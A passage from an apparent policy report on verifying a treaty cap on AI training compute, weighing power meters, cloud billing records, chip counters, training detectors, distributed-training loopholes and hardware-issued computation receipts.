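where F is now the number of operations the chip performs per second at a given moment, r is the energy that each one takes, and P₀ is overhead such as the draw of an idle chip and its cooling. The inspector's meter shows only P. If r were constant and P₀ known, the inspector could calculate F. But in measurements on an A100, the energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 between number formats and by a factor of 1.9 with the numbers that the chip was multiplying. Even an idle chip drew anywhere from 63 to 96 watts, depending partly on what it had just been doing. The same electricity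 bill is therefore consistent with a little expensive work or a lot of cheap work.

To find out how much an operator could hide, they assume that the declared work really took place and that the meter is perfect. Inspectors must accept any energy total that honest work could have produced. If the declared work used less energy than it might have, the difference could have gone to hidden work. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The largest amount that the meter cannot exclude, as a share of the machine's capacity in the declared format, is the smaller of these two limits:

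β = min[ h(r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + b, (1 − h)γ ]

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work takes up. The energy per declared operation lies between r_low and r_high, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The term b allows for uncertainty about overhead, and γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one. An operator that declares little work can attribute little energy to it, while declaring full use of the machine leaves no time for hidden work. The worst case is declared work that takes up 42% of capacity, where β reaches 1.16. β can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format.

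This bound is deliberately pessimistic because it combines the values most favorable to a cheat, whether or not anyone could achieve them together. But Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of capacity. If both figures carried over to the example facility, its operator could hide between 1.1 × 10^26 and 3.0 × 10^26 operations a month, or 11 to 30 times the cap.

Inspectors do much better if they can restrict what the operator may do and re-run the declared work under the conditions they observed. In the most restricted case that Kimpson and colleagues consider, β falls to 0.059, a twentyfold improvement. At the example facility, the operator could still hide 1.5 × 10^25 operations a month, or about nine times the cap over six months. If the treaty instead allowed 10^27 operations, as in Aguirre's proposal, the operator would need more than five years to hide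 a run that large.

The measurements come from single, older chips and rely on the chips' own energy counter instead of an outside meter. Newer chips may behave differently. A better meter would not change much, because random noise averages out over a month and the energy per operation depends on the operator's choices. Baker and colleagues had hoped that inspectors could model the relation between power and operations with small errors for any given workload. The new figures suggest that this works only if the inspectors already know a lot about the workload. Without that knowledge, power meters are more useful for counting the hours that chips were active.

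The cost of metering depends on where the meters go. A few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data center, but their total includes cooling, network equipment and ordinary processors, whose consumption inspectors have to estimate and subtract. Meters on each server's power supply come closer to measuring the chips alone. Measuring every chip precisely may mean redesigning servers and adding a device to each of thousands of chips. Wherever the meters are, inspectors also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

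Finer measurement also reveals more. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, sampled the power draw of a single H200 chip ten million times a second and could distinguish training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers recovered a model's design from a chip's magnetic field. An inspector interested only in quantity does not need such detail, because calculating β uses the total energy over the period, which a sealed meter could report as one number a month. Baker and colleagues also propose that inspectors read the devices on site under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do, and that the owner be allowed to examine a random sample for unauthorized functions.

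### Records that cloud companies already keep

Counting chip-hours takes no new equipment where a company rents out its chips, because the company already tracks usage for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes what these companies record, drawing on interviews and on the privacy policies of large and small providers. They know which hardware each customer had and for how long, to the second or the hour for chips rented on demand. Customers can hardly falsify these records. The companies also record power draw and network traffic, and some record how busy each chip and its memory are. They do not normally keep or inspect customers' code and data.

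*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes an audit procedure based on these records. The company calculates each customer's operations using the method in the European Commission's guidelines, then checks that the total across all jobs agrees with the hours it billed. If it cannot measure utilization, it may use a default value. The default matters most near a threshold. A customer who rents 6 million chip-hours is counted as performing 8.6 × 10^24 operations at a default of 40%, which is below the example cap, but performs 1.08 × 10^25 if true utilization is 50%. A regulator who wanted an upper bound would have to set the default close to the highest utilization that anyone achieves, or use the peak speed and accept that more lawful customers will exceed the threshold and face questions.

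The audit reveals who rents how much computing power and when, so a competitor might guess from it that a customer has begun to train a new model. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates the audit as relatively invasive, partly for this reason, and would limit it to customers above a certain number of chip-hours in places with a high risk of prohibited use. Such a limit works well with the upper bound, because a customer who has rented fewer than 2.8 million chip-hours in total at the example facility cannot have trained a model above the cap there, even at peak speed. The company would therefore not have to name that customer to inspectors.

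A customer could still stay below the limit at each of several companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* considers a developer who partly trains a model with one provider and then moves it to the next. It recommends recording the computing speed available to each customer as well as their total operations, because a customer with enough chips to train a very large model can be noticed before the total passes a threshold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that companies share information with each other, as banks do to detect fraud. This would catch more evasion but also spread customers' activity data among competing providers.

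Billing records are good evidence against a dishonest customer but much weaker against a dishonest provider. If one company both owns the chips and develops the models, no independent party sends a bill. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes the same gap for chips that developers keep on their own premises. Domestic regulators can punish false records and check records against chip purchases and electricity bills. A rival state would have to assume that the operator's government could make all of these match.

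### Counters on the chip and the manufacturer's telemetry

The most direct way to learn how many operations a chip performed is to have the chip count them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that H100s already have counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. A reliable count would remove the uncertainty about utilization and energy per operation. But it would still include recomputation, and inspectors could not tell from it which run the operations belonged to.

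Reading the counters can slow a chip's work greatly or not at all. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used only basic physical measurements that the chips always provide, which did not slow them down. It contrasts this with another study that collected detailed counters for each small program on the chip, at an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300%, so a workload that normally takes an hour would take between 13 and 54 hours. A commercial data center could not run that way, although inspectors might collect the detailed counters for a small sample of the work.

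The larger problem is trust, because manufacturers built these counters for debugging and the operator controls the software that reads them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them the weakest of the designs for counting a chip's operations when the operator wants to cheat. It also describes a proposal to put thousands of small security circuits on each chip to track a permitted amount of use. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. But by one estimate it cites, leading manufacturers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. O'Gara and colleagues consider the possibility of hardware that reports only the quantity of computation, which would be close to ideal for a plain cap.

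Some operators already send similar measurements to the company that made their chips. NVIDIA offers a free service called Fleet Intelligence. A program on the customer's computers collects the chips' power draw, temperature, utilization, memory bandwidth, errors and configuration, and sends the data to NVIDIA's cloud service, where the customer can view them. The program cannot change the machine's settings, and anyone can inspect its source code. When it announced the software, NVIDIA stressed that customers choose whether to install it and that its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

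Fleet Intelligence shows that continuous reporting from large numbers of chips is practical and cheap, but it would make a poor treaty instrument in its present form. Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that an operator with something to hide can decline to install it. The service can check cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but only on the two newest generations, which leaves out the H100. Even on those chips, the program that reports utilization runs on the operator's own computer. The service also collects much more than a total. Jacobs reports that the data can show where each chip is, and a cluster's faults and configuration may also interest a rival. A Chinese operator would be sending all of this to an American company.

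| Way of measuring | Already in place? | Cost | What it reveals beyond the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter for the whole site | Usually | Low: a few standard meters | When the site is busy, if read often |
| Power meters on servers or chips | Partly, for maintenance | High for precise readings of every chip | Type of workload; possibly details of the model |
| Cloud billing records | Yes, where chips are for rent | Low: mostly staff time | Customers' names, hardware and hours |
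| Existing chip counters | Yes | None for basic readings; a severe slowdown for detailed ones | Type of workload; memory and network use |
| Tamper-resistant chip counters | No | Years of development and new chips | Little, if they report only the total |
| Manufacturer's telemetry | Only where customers install it | Free to the operator | Location, faults, configuration, pattern of use |

Domestic regulators could start with billing records and a conservative estimate of utilization, and ask for counter readings when a customer comes close to the threshold. For rival states, no current measurement seems accurate enough to account for all the operations at a facility with 100,000 chips under a cap of 10^25 operations. Rival states could write the cap in chip-hours to avoid converting chip-hours into operations, but a developer who raised utilization from 40% to 50% would then do a quarter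 more training with the same allowance.

They could also reduce the number of chip-hours that need an explanation. Scher and Thiergart propose a limit on connections between groups of chips, which doesn't depend on how efficiently the chips work or how much they recompute. A group of 128 chips would need about two and a half years at peak speed to reach 10^25 operations by itself. If the example facility kept all but 3,900 of its chips in such groups, the simple upper bound would cover the remaining chips for a month. For a six-month period, it would cover about 640 chips outside the groups. Inspectors would not need to know the utilization of any chip. However, the operator would lose the use of fast connections for nearly all its chips. The arrangement would also fail if developers learned to train one model across many groups despite the slow connections, a risk that Scher and Thiergart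 take seriously.

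## Whether training took place

If a treaty caps training but leaves inference free, inspectors can also reduce the number of chip-hours that need an explanation by excluding those spent on inference. They don't need to know the utilization or count the operations for these chip-hours, because no amount of inference breaks the cap. Suppose the example facility spends 95% of its 72 million chip-hours in a month answering customers' questions, and inspectors can confirm this. To fit a run of 10^25 operations into the remaining 3.6 million chip-hours, the operator would need a utilization of 77%, whereas developers commonly reach about 50% in training.

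As under a complete ban on training, inspectors need to learn only whether each chip-hour helped change a model's weights. Under a cap, this is most useful where training makes up a small part of a facility's work. If the operator spends half its chip-hours on lawful training, inspectors who know only which chip-hours went to training still have 36 million to explain, and the operator could easily hide a forbidden run among them.

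### The physical trace of a gradient update

Only training adds a backward pass and a gradient update to the forward pass. During the update, the chip does very little arithmetic for each weight but has to fetch numbers from memory and write the new value back. Its arithmetic units are idle for much of this time, so the chip draws less power than during the two passes. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current supplied to a chip and found that the update was the clearest sign of training in the signal.

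Large training runs also leave a trace in the power draw of the whole building. Thousands of chips work on different parts of the same batch of data and have to combine their results before the next update. They compute less while they exchange data, so their power draw falls together. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulated data center, it falls by about 30% roughly once a second. The power draw of chips that serve customers doesn't rise and fall together in this way, because they start and finish requests at different times.

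Rahman and Tajdari argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that an operator can never fully hide the energy training uses. Because of the backward pass, training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference, and an operator can spread this energy out but not avoid it. The argument seems sound, but an inspector needs a trustworthy count of tokens to apply the ratio. Without one, a chip that uses three times the energy may have served three times as many requests. Most detectors therefore look at how the readings change over time, either in addition to how high they are or instead of it.

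### Experiments with sensors on the chip

Four studies from 2026 tested whether such traces are enough to recognize training. Three used real chips, and the fourth simulated the power draw of a whole facility.

| Study | Signal | Readings per second | Hardware | Largest model trained | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | Nine counters built into the chip | 1 | Nine chip models, up to 8 chips at once | 70 billion parameters | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours |
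| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current | 10 million | One H200 | 21 billion parameters | 1,610 recordings of five seconds |
| *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | Supply current | 200,000 | One H200 | 168 million parameters | 23.4 hours |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole facility | 20 | Simulated | Simulated | Five-minute and 24-hour traces |

Rahman and Tajdari recorded how busy the chip and its memory were, the memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going to and from the rest of the computer. Their workloads included training, inference, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They fitted a random forest of 400 decision trees that each vote on whether a stretch of readings looks like training. On 30-second stretches from runs not used in the fitting, it was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of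 the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. When they fitted it on eight chip models, it classified undisguised work on the ninth with at least 99% accuracy, so inspectors may not need examples from every new chip.

The researchers also tested ways an operator might disguise training. Over five rounds, they devised 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. Disguise lowers detection, most of all when the operator has studied the detector. The classifier's accuracy averaged 95.2% against disguises it had not been trained on, or 92.2% including those designed with knowledge of how it works. The hardest of these reduced accuracy to between 43% and 87%. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected all of them. Training spread over several chips was harder to hide than training on one, and the classifier detected at least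 99.6% of it. This is encouraging because a forbidden run would need hundreds or thousands of chips.

Because the operator controls the software that reads the counters, it could report invented readings, or replay those of an innocent workload while doing something else. Rahman and Tajdari assume future hardware that prevents this. (Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft agreement would depend on being able to tell training from inference.)

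Gargiulo and Kulp avoid the problem by using a probe that inspectors could own, a coil clamped around the chip's power cables. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and their classifier was 97% accurate on models it had not seen. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested each disguise with a classifier fitted to the others, which caught at least 99% of the training under three disguises but only 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a test for just the dip in power during the gradient update raised the last figure to at least 98%.

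It is less certain how well such a classifier works on other people's workloads. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson applied two published versions to his own recordings from the same type of chip. One labeled all prompt processing as training. The other rarely made this mistake but completely missed one of the concealed training runs. His recordings differed from the original ones in sampling rate and workload design, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods. But inspectors would also have to apply a classifier to workloads its designers had never seen, and they wouldn't know in advance which of these errors to expect.

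Kimpson's own detector takes the opposite approach, which Scher and Thiergart had proposed. He fitted it only to recordings of permitted work, so that anything else would stand out. The recordings covered a small language model reading prompts, the same model generating text, and the chip sitting idle. The detector, an isolation forest, repeatedly divides the recordings at random and counts the divisions needed to separate one stretch from the rest. Unusual stretches need fewer divisions. The monitor raised an alarm when three out of five overlapping five-second stretches looked unusual.

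On the test day, the recordings contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden in ordinary inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor found all 188, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These results depend on the reference recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson included only text generation in the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, an error inspectors would soon have noticed. When he mixed training into the reference, the monitor missed hidden training and raised no alarms on permitted work, so nothing would have alerted inspectors to the problem. In some cases, a few percent of training in the reference was enough to cause this. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording. They would also have to record on several days, because in a small side test,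 a monitor using a reference from a few minutes of one session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. They could occasionally run known training on the chip to test the monitor, although a monitor with a corrupted reference may still detect ordinary training and miss a disguised run.

An alarm from this monitor means the chip did something undeclared, which need not be training. The monitor gave an alarm nearly all the time while the chip did undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged a run that calculated updates but discarded them, so nothing was trained. Alarms for any undeclared work might be acceptable for a company with a few stable workloads, but a cloud company could hardly record in advance everything its customers might run.

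### One meter for a whole facility

Kimpson and colleagues look for the common rhythm of training in a facility's total power draw. The rhythm drifts because one slow or overheated chip can delay thousands of others, so a test for a fixed frequency soon stops matching it. In their simulations, one such test detected 98% of the runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those that drifted moderately. Their method cuts the recording into short, overlapping frames and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then searches for a path through the frames that follows strong frequencies without large jumps in frequency between frames. If the best path is strong enough, the method reports training.

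The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. This is much slower than a probe on a chip, but a billing meter that reports every few minutes would be too slow to pick up the rhythm. Disguise makes detection less likely here too, but in small experiments on a real chip, the most effective disguises required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

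Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of their simulated data center on published descriptions of power use, but they had to construct the inference part themselves and have not checked it against measurements. In most of their tests, the main training run takes up 90% of the AI load. They still found every run when they tried shares down to 20%, but a forbidden run at the example facility could take up as little as 1.6% of the chips. Any large lawful run would also have a rhythm, and the meter can't show which run a rhythm belongs to. Some kinds of bulk inference may resemble training, and batteries between the chips and the meter, which operators may install anyway to protect the power grid, can smooth the rhythm away. The method thus seems better suited to a site where the operator has declared only inference than to one where some training is lawful.

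### False alarms across 100,000 chips

Kimpson's test of a single chip produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours. As a crude extrapolation, if every chip at the example facility produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour, or eight million a month. The one alarm came while the chip was idle. There were none while it was generating text, but that part of the test lasted less than half an hour. When an event has not happened in t hours of watching, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/t per hour, so Kimpson's data cannot rule out 6.3 false alarms an hour on a busy chip. By the same rule, to be confident of at most one false alarm a month across the facility, inspectors would first have to watch permitted work for 216 million chip-hours, or three months of the whole facility's time, without any alarm.

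The models in these experiments were also small. Kimpson's had 168 million parameters, about 2,400 times fewer than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In both experiments that used supply current, every five-second stretch that counted as training contained a complete gradient update. But Scher and Thiergart estimate that Llama 3.1 405B took about 6.2 seconds to process each batch, so a five-second stretch could fall between two updates. That pace is also slower than the slowest rhythm the facility method searched for, about one cycle every 3.3 seconds. Inspectors could observe for longer, but these experiments don't show how well the detectors would then perform.

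Inspectors could hardly investigate chips one at a time, so they would have to pool the signals. A run of 10^25 operations spread over six months would keep about 1,600 chips busy, whereas false alarms are brief and scattered across the building. If 0.1% of the chips were in false alarm at any moment, that would be 100 chips, give or take about 10 if the alarms are independent. Even if the detector flagged only 43% of the hidden run, nearly 700 more chips would be in alarm. Inspectors could ignore any total below 200 and still notice the run at once.

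The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that errors on different chips are independent. A software update or a new kind of customer request can affect thousands of chips on the same day. With Rahman and Tajdari's false positive rate of 3.06%, about 3,060 chips would look like training at any moment. If a change in lawful work raised the rate to 5%, that number would grow by almost 2,000, more than the hidden run would add.

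Inspectors can also pool readings over time. For each five-minute observation, Kimpson and colleagues calculate p, the chance that inference alone would produce a rhythm at least as strong. They convert it into a score

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

and multiply the scores of successive observations. An alarm follows when the product exceeds 1,000. An observation with p = 0.5 multiplies the product by 0.71 and so reduces it, while one with p = 0.0002 multiplies it by 35, and two of those are enough for an alarm. At an honest facility the scores average 1. If the observations are independent, the chance that the product ever passes 1,000 is then at most one in a thousand, however long the inspectors watch. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms.

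But pooling evidence doesn't help if a disguised run looks, on average, no more suspicious than inference. This was true of 25 of the 200 simulated runs under the best disguise, so watching them for longer than a day would not have exposed them.

### Inference that serves training

Even a perfect sensor can detect only whether a particular chip was training, and much of the computation that goes into a new model may take place on chips that never update weights. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as writing a program, a scoring system judges the attempts, and gradient updates make the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an informal post on verification, generating and scoring them makes up most of the work. Developers also use existing models to write synthetic data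 for training other models. A sensor on chips that generate or score attempts, or write synthetic data, would correctly classify their work as inference.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. It also points to methods that improve a finished model's answers by using more computation on each one. A cap on training does not cover this computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that governments and researchers concentrated on training because it was, for a time, the source of models' capability. It assesses 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on inference. Many are already in place on commercial platforms, but they work much less well against a capable operator who does not cooperate.

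The parties to a treaty would have to decide how much of this inference to count. In an invented example, a developer uses 4 × 10^24 operations on gradient updates, including the forward and backward passes that lead to them, and another 1.6 × 10^25 on generating attempts. If the treaty counts only the updates, the run is well below the cap of 10^25, and inspectors can use sensors to identify which chip-hours to examine. But developers then have an incentive to shift work into generating attempts.

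If the treaty counts all inference whose output goes into training, the run comes to 2 × 10^25, or twice the cap. This rule fits the purpose of a cap best, but inspectors would need to learn what happened to the output afterward, which no power meter or counter can show. An answer to a customer would count as plain inference if the operator deleted it, but as part of a training run if the operator trained a model on it a year later. The parties would also have to decide whether to count attempts that the developer discards, and which company's total should include the inference when one company trains on text written by another's model.

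A fixed multiplier would avoid these questions. The treaty could count each operation used for updates five times, which would again put the run at 2 × 10^25, and inspectors would need no information about the inference. But a developer that used 4 × 10^24 operations to learn from ordinary text, and generated nothing, would receive the same count for a fifth of the computation. The parties could instead limit all computation on a developer's clusters, but this would also restrict service to customers.

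The multiplier looks the most practical option between rival states because it makes some allowance for generated attempts without requiring anyone to trace outputs or restrict customers. But it would be unfair to some developers, and the parties would have to revise it as training methods change.

### Limiting bandwidth so that less needs watching

Inspectors have less to observe if the chips cannot take part in a large training run at all. Scher and Thiergart's proposal to put slow connections between groups of chips makes use of how much more data training has to send than inference. They work out the difference for Llama 3.1 405B. In a common arrangement, each group of 128 chips processes part of a batch, sends out one number for each of the model's 405 billion weights and receives the averages back. At two bytes per number, this comes to about 810 GB in each direction for every batch,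 and with 6.2 seconds per batch the connection has to carry

810 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s

For inference, the same group would take in about 40,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 KB/s, about 1.5 million times less.

Methods for training over slow connections narrow this gap. Scher and Thiergart allow for exchanges a hundred times smaller and a hundred times less frequent, in which case training would still need 13.1 MB/s. They suggest a limit of 125 KB/s, which is enough for text but about a hundred times too slow for such a run. They call their figures illustrative. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* uses Google's traffic of 480 trillion tokens a month to derive nearly the same limit, 100 KB/s for a rack with the capacity of about 100 H100s.

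At 125 KB/s, loading the model onto the chips would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow a fast connection at intervals, perhaps once every 48 hours, through a switch that inspectors can watch. Inspectors would also have to ensure that no hidden radio link connects the groups, for example by enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks signals. Operators could fit this equipment to existing chips, but they could remove it quickly if their state left the treaty. O'Gara and colleagues consider building the limit into the hardware, with fixed groups of chips or an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or their total bandwidth.

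Reinforcement learning weakens this method too, because racks with slow connections could generate most of the attempts while a smaller number of chips elsewhere computed the updates. The post concludes that current versions of these checks would hardly slow such training. Its author would want at least one of three additions:

- proof that declared inference accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory
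- re-running of outputs that leaves less than 0.01% of the traffic open to misuse
- wiping of the chips' memory every few minutes

These methods would expose very different amounts of information. Somebody must have the model to re-run outputs or estimate how much computation they took. In a memory wipe, the chips fill their memory with random-looking data generated from an agreed starting number, and inspectors query a sample to check that the data are there. The operator then reloads an approved model. Inspectors learn nothing about its content, but the check has to cover more than 99.99% of the memory, since a 1 GB model would take up only 0.005% of a rack's memory. The post, written after about a week's work on the question, calls frequent wipes possibly impractical. Its author later became more hopeful about proving memory use and re-running outputs.

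### What raw traces can give away

The same sensors may record much more than whether a chip was training. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers recovered both the design and the weights of neural networks from physical signals. Other attacks reconstructed users' text from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialized parts. The text determines which parts become active, so an observer who can tell them apart learns something about what the user wrote. Rahman and Tajdari mention an attack that used the magnetic field around a chip's power cables, which is where Gargiulo and Kulp clamp their probe. Such attacks may be much harder in a rack of chips that serve thousands of people at once, but a rival state could keep the recordings and try again when methods improve.

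Inspectors can tell whether training took place from lower-quality recordings than these. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their data from 10 million to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%. Their classifier also works with at most 30 numbers per recording, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band. A sealed device could calculate these numbers, report yes or no, and delete the recording. Faster sampling may still help detect disguised training, since the comparison of sampling rates covered only undisguised work.

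Kimpson's method requires inspectors, or a device they trust, to keep reference recordings of the operator's permitted work. If these stopped matching the operator's current work, a rival might learn that the operator had changed its model, and when.

Even counters that report once a second can give away some information about a model's size. One of Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings is the amount of memory in use. In a common format each weight takes two bytes, so a chip with 140 GB in use can hold at most 70 billion weights in that format.

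## Model size and which computation belongs to which model

Inspectors can't tell whether a developer kept to the cap just from knowing that its model has at most 70 billion weights, since a small model can take as much computation to train as a large one. Under a limit on training runs, they have to know how many operations went into each model's weights, which they can't learn from facility totals. Suppose the example facility declares three training runs of 4 × 10^24 operations each, and the inspectors can account for all its other chip-hours. Each run seems well below the cap of 10^25. But if the second and third runs each continued from the previous run's weights, the operator has trained a single model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

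### How one run can look like several

A developer could evade a compute cap by splitting a training run into parts that each stay below it. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large payment into small ones to stay below a reporting threshold. The simplest way is to split the run over time, by continuing from the partly trained weights under another account or with another cloud company.

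Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, has the same form and is usually innocent. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and then makes ten specialized versions, each with another 5 × 10^23. If every version starts from the original model, each took 8.5 × 10^24 operations in total, and the developer has complied. If each version starts from the one before, the tenth took 1.3 × 10^25, which exceeds the cap. The chips perform 1.3 × 10^25 operations in both cases, so inspectors can't distinguish them by counting operations.

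A run can also spread over several sites at once. Each site may train its own copy of the model on different data, with the sites regularly averaging their changes. Alternatively, the sites may train separate parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end.

Inspectors therefore need to be able to find out where each run's starting weights came from, and whether simultaneous runs exchanged updates or merged their weights. They don't need to see the weights, only to know which runs are connected. Often they don't need even that, because they can start by assuming that everything a developer trained went into one model. If the total compute is below 10^25, the developer has complied. If it is above, the developer has a reason to show that some of its runs are separate, and it can choose which runs to give evidence for.

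### Training across distant sites

Until recently, inspectors could have assumed that a large run took place in one building, because ordinary training needs fast connections between the chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes how the DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) methods weakened this assumption. Each site makes many gradient updates to its own copy of the model before the sites average their changes. A later version exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues, and a 2026 version tolerates failed hardware and can use different types of chips in the same run.

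Developers have trained models over the internet in this way. INTELLECT-1 synchronized its sites once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). The developers of the more recent Covenant-72B compressed their updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and their chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. Rahman cites a 2025 study that considered it technically feasible to join 23 large data centers into one 10-gigawatt system with 4,800 km of optical fiber. Rahman's own simulations suggest that ordinary internet connections would make a very large run more expensive but still possible.

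*Distributed and Decentralised Training* recommends separate terms for a company linking its own data centers and a project pooling chips from many independent owners. The difference matters to inspectors because the company can declare all its sites together, while a pooled project may have no single operator who knows everything that went into the model.

The MIRI draft tries to cover both by counting chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections, or are "networked to perform workloads together". The last criterion depends on what the chips do, so inspectors can't check it from a register. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the owner of a small site could deny that the site belonged to anything larger. MIRI has since limited the memory of an unregistered cluster to 1,280 GB, which brings more small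 sites into the register. It also expects whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to expose connections between sites. These additions are sensible, but they mainly help to find the chips. Inspectors still have to learn whose model a registered site is working on.

### Adding up a customer's jobs

Seferis and Fist argue that cloud companies could detect most split runs with records they already have. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host the largest training runs, that each checks its customers' identities, and that the companies report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using identifiers instead of names. They also assume a developer wants to finish its model within about 18 months. They count a scheme as a success if it forces a cheating developer to take three years or more, because other models will have overtaken the result by then.

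Their method sorts jobs by total operations, operations per second and the bandwidth between machines, with a threshold for each. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, and one above only some of them counts as potential training. The threshold for total operations has to be far below the legal one because the parts of a split run are small. For a legal threshold of 10^26 they suggest 10^24, which would correspond to 10^23 under the example treaty. For each customer, the method then adds up the operations of jobs that ran one after another, and of jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a certain amount of data. If the total reaches the legal threshold, inspectors take a closer look.

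This method assumes, without verifying, that successive jobs trained the same weights. The central body therefore learns how much each customer trained but nothing about the ancestry of its models. The drawback is that honest customers, including the developer with ten separate versions of one model, would face more inspections. Seferis and Fist accept this because few companies train at such a scale.

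They also argue that a customer can disguise training only by adding activity, not by removing operations the training needs. Rahman and Tajdari object in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the scheme fails if customers can pass off training as other work. The objection is weaker against the sorting step, which would flag a large climate simulation as readily as a training run, but it applies fully to the inspection that follows, where somebody has to tell the two apart.

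Runs split across sites are the harder case. Seferis and Fist say that their method fails if the parts hardly communicate, for example because a developer trains the experts of a mixture-of-experts model separately. They doubted that large-scale training could work with so little communication, partly because the published experiments covered only models of up to a billion parameters on four servers. Covenant-72B has since weakened that argument. A model with 10^11 weights at two bytes each takes up 200 GB. If its developer could combine Covenant-72B's compression with INTELLECT-1's 38-minute interval between exchanges, each site would send roughly 1.4 GB at a time, or about 600 KB/s on average. A cloud company could easily overlook this traffic, although Seferis and Fist point out that exchanges at regular intervals form a recognizable pattern. The rate is also almost five times the limit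 of 125 KB/s that Scher and Thiergart suggest for a group of 128 chips.

All of this depends on knowing who the customer is. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) warned that shell companies could hide an owner, which would also weaken any exchange of customer data between providers. An article in the AI policy publication Transformer, *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, suggests that a government could run such an exchange. Replacing names with identifiers would give large customers little privacy, because there are so few that outsiders could often guess who they are. The exchange would be much harder to arrange between rival states, and Seferis and Fist themselves regard international coordination as the main obstacle.

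Some methods don't depend on identity. In one, chips save hashed snapshots of the weights at random times, and inspectors check a sample of chips. Shavit proves that a developer can't lower the risk of detection under this method by using more chips for less time each, because the total chip time stays the same.

### Receipts that travel with the data

Inspectors would not have to infer connections afterward if the chips recorded them during the work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes to put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", through which all data to and from the chip must pass. These processors would issue receipts, which state how much computation went into a result. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out the procedure for training on many chips:

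1. The operator turns the chip off for long enough to clear its memory, so that nothing from earlier work remains.
2. When the chip starts again, the guarantee processor gives itself a new session number and sets its count of operations to zero.
3. While the chip works, the processor counts the operations. It might do this with the chip's own counters, from the code that the chip runs, or roughly from power draw.
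4. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches its whole log. The log lists every session whose work could have influenced the data, with the number of operations in each.
5. The receiving processor adds any sessions that are new to it. If it already has a session in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
6. When data leave the cluster, the processor can attach a signed certificate with the log.

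If n_i is the count for session i in the log that accompanies a set of weights, the weights took

C = n_1 + n_2 + n_3 + …

operations to produce. The processors have to keep the counts separate because chips in training constantly send data back and forth. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a chip, here called A, that performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the processors kept only running totals, A would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With separate counts, both logs end at 3,000:

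| Step | Log at chip A | Log at chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

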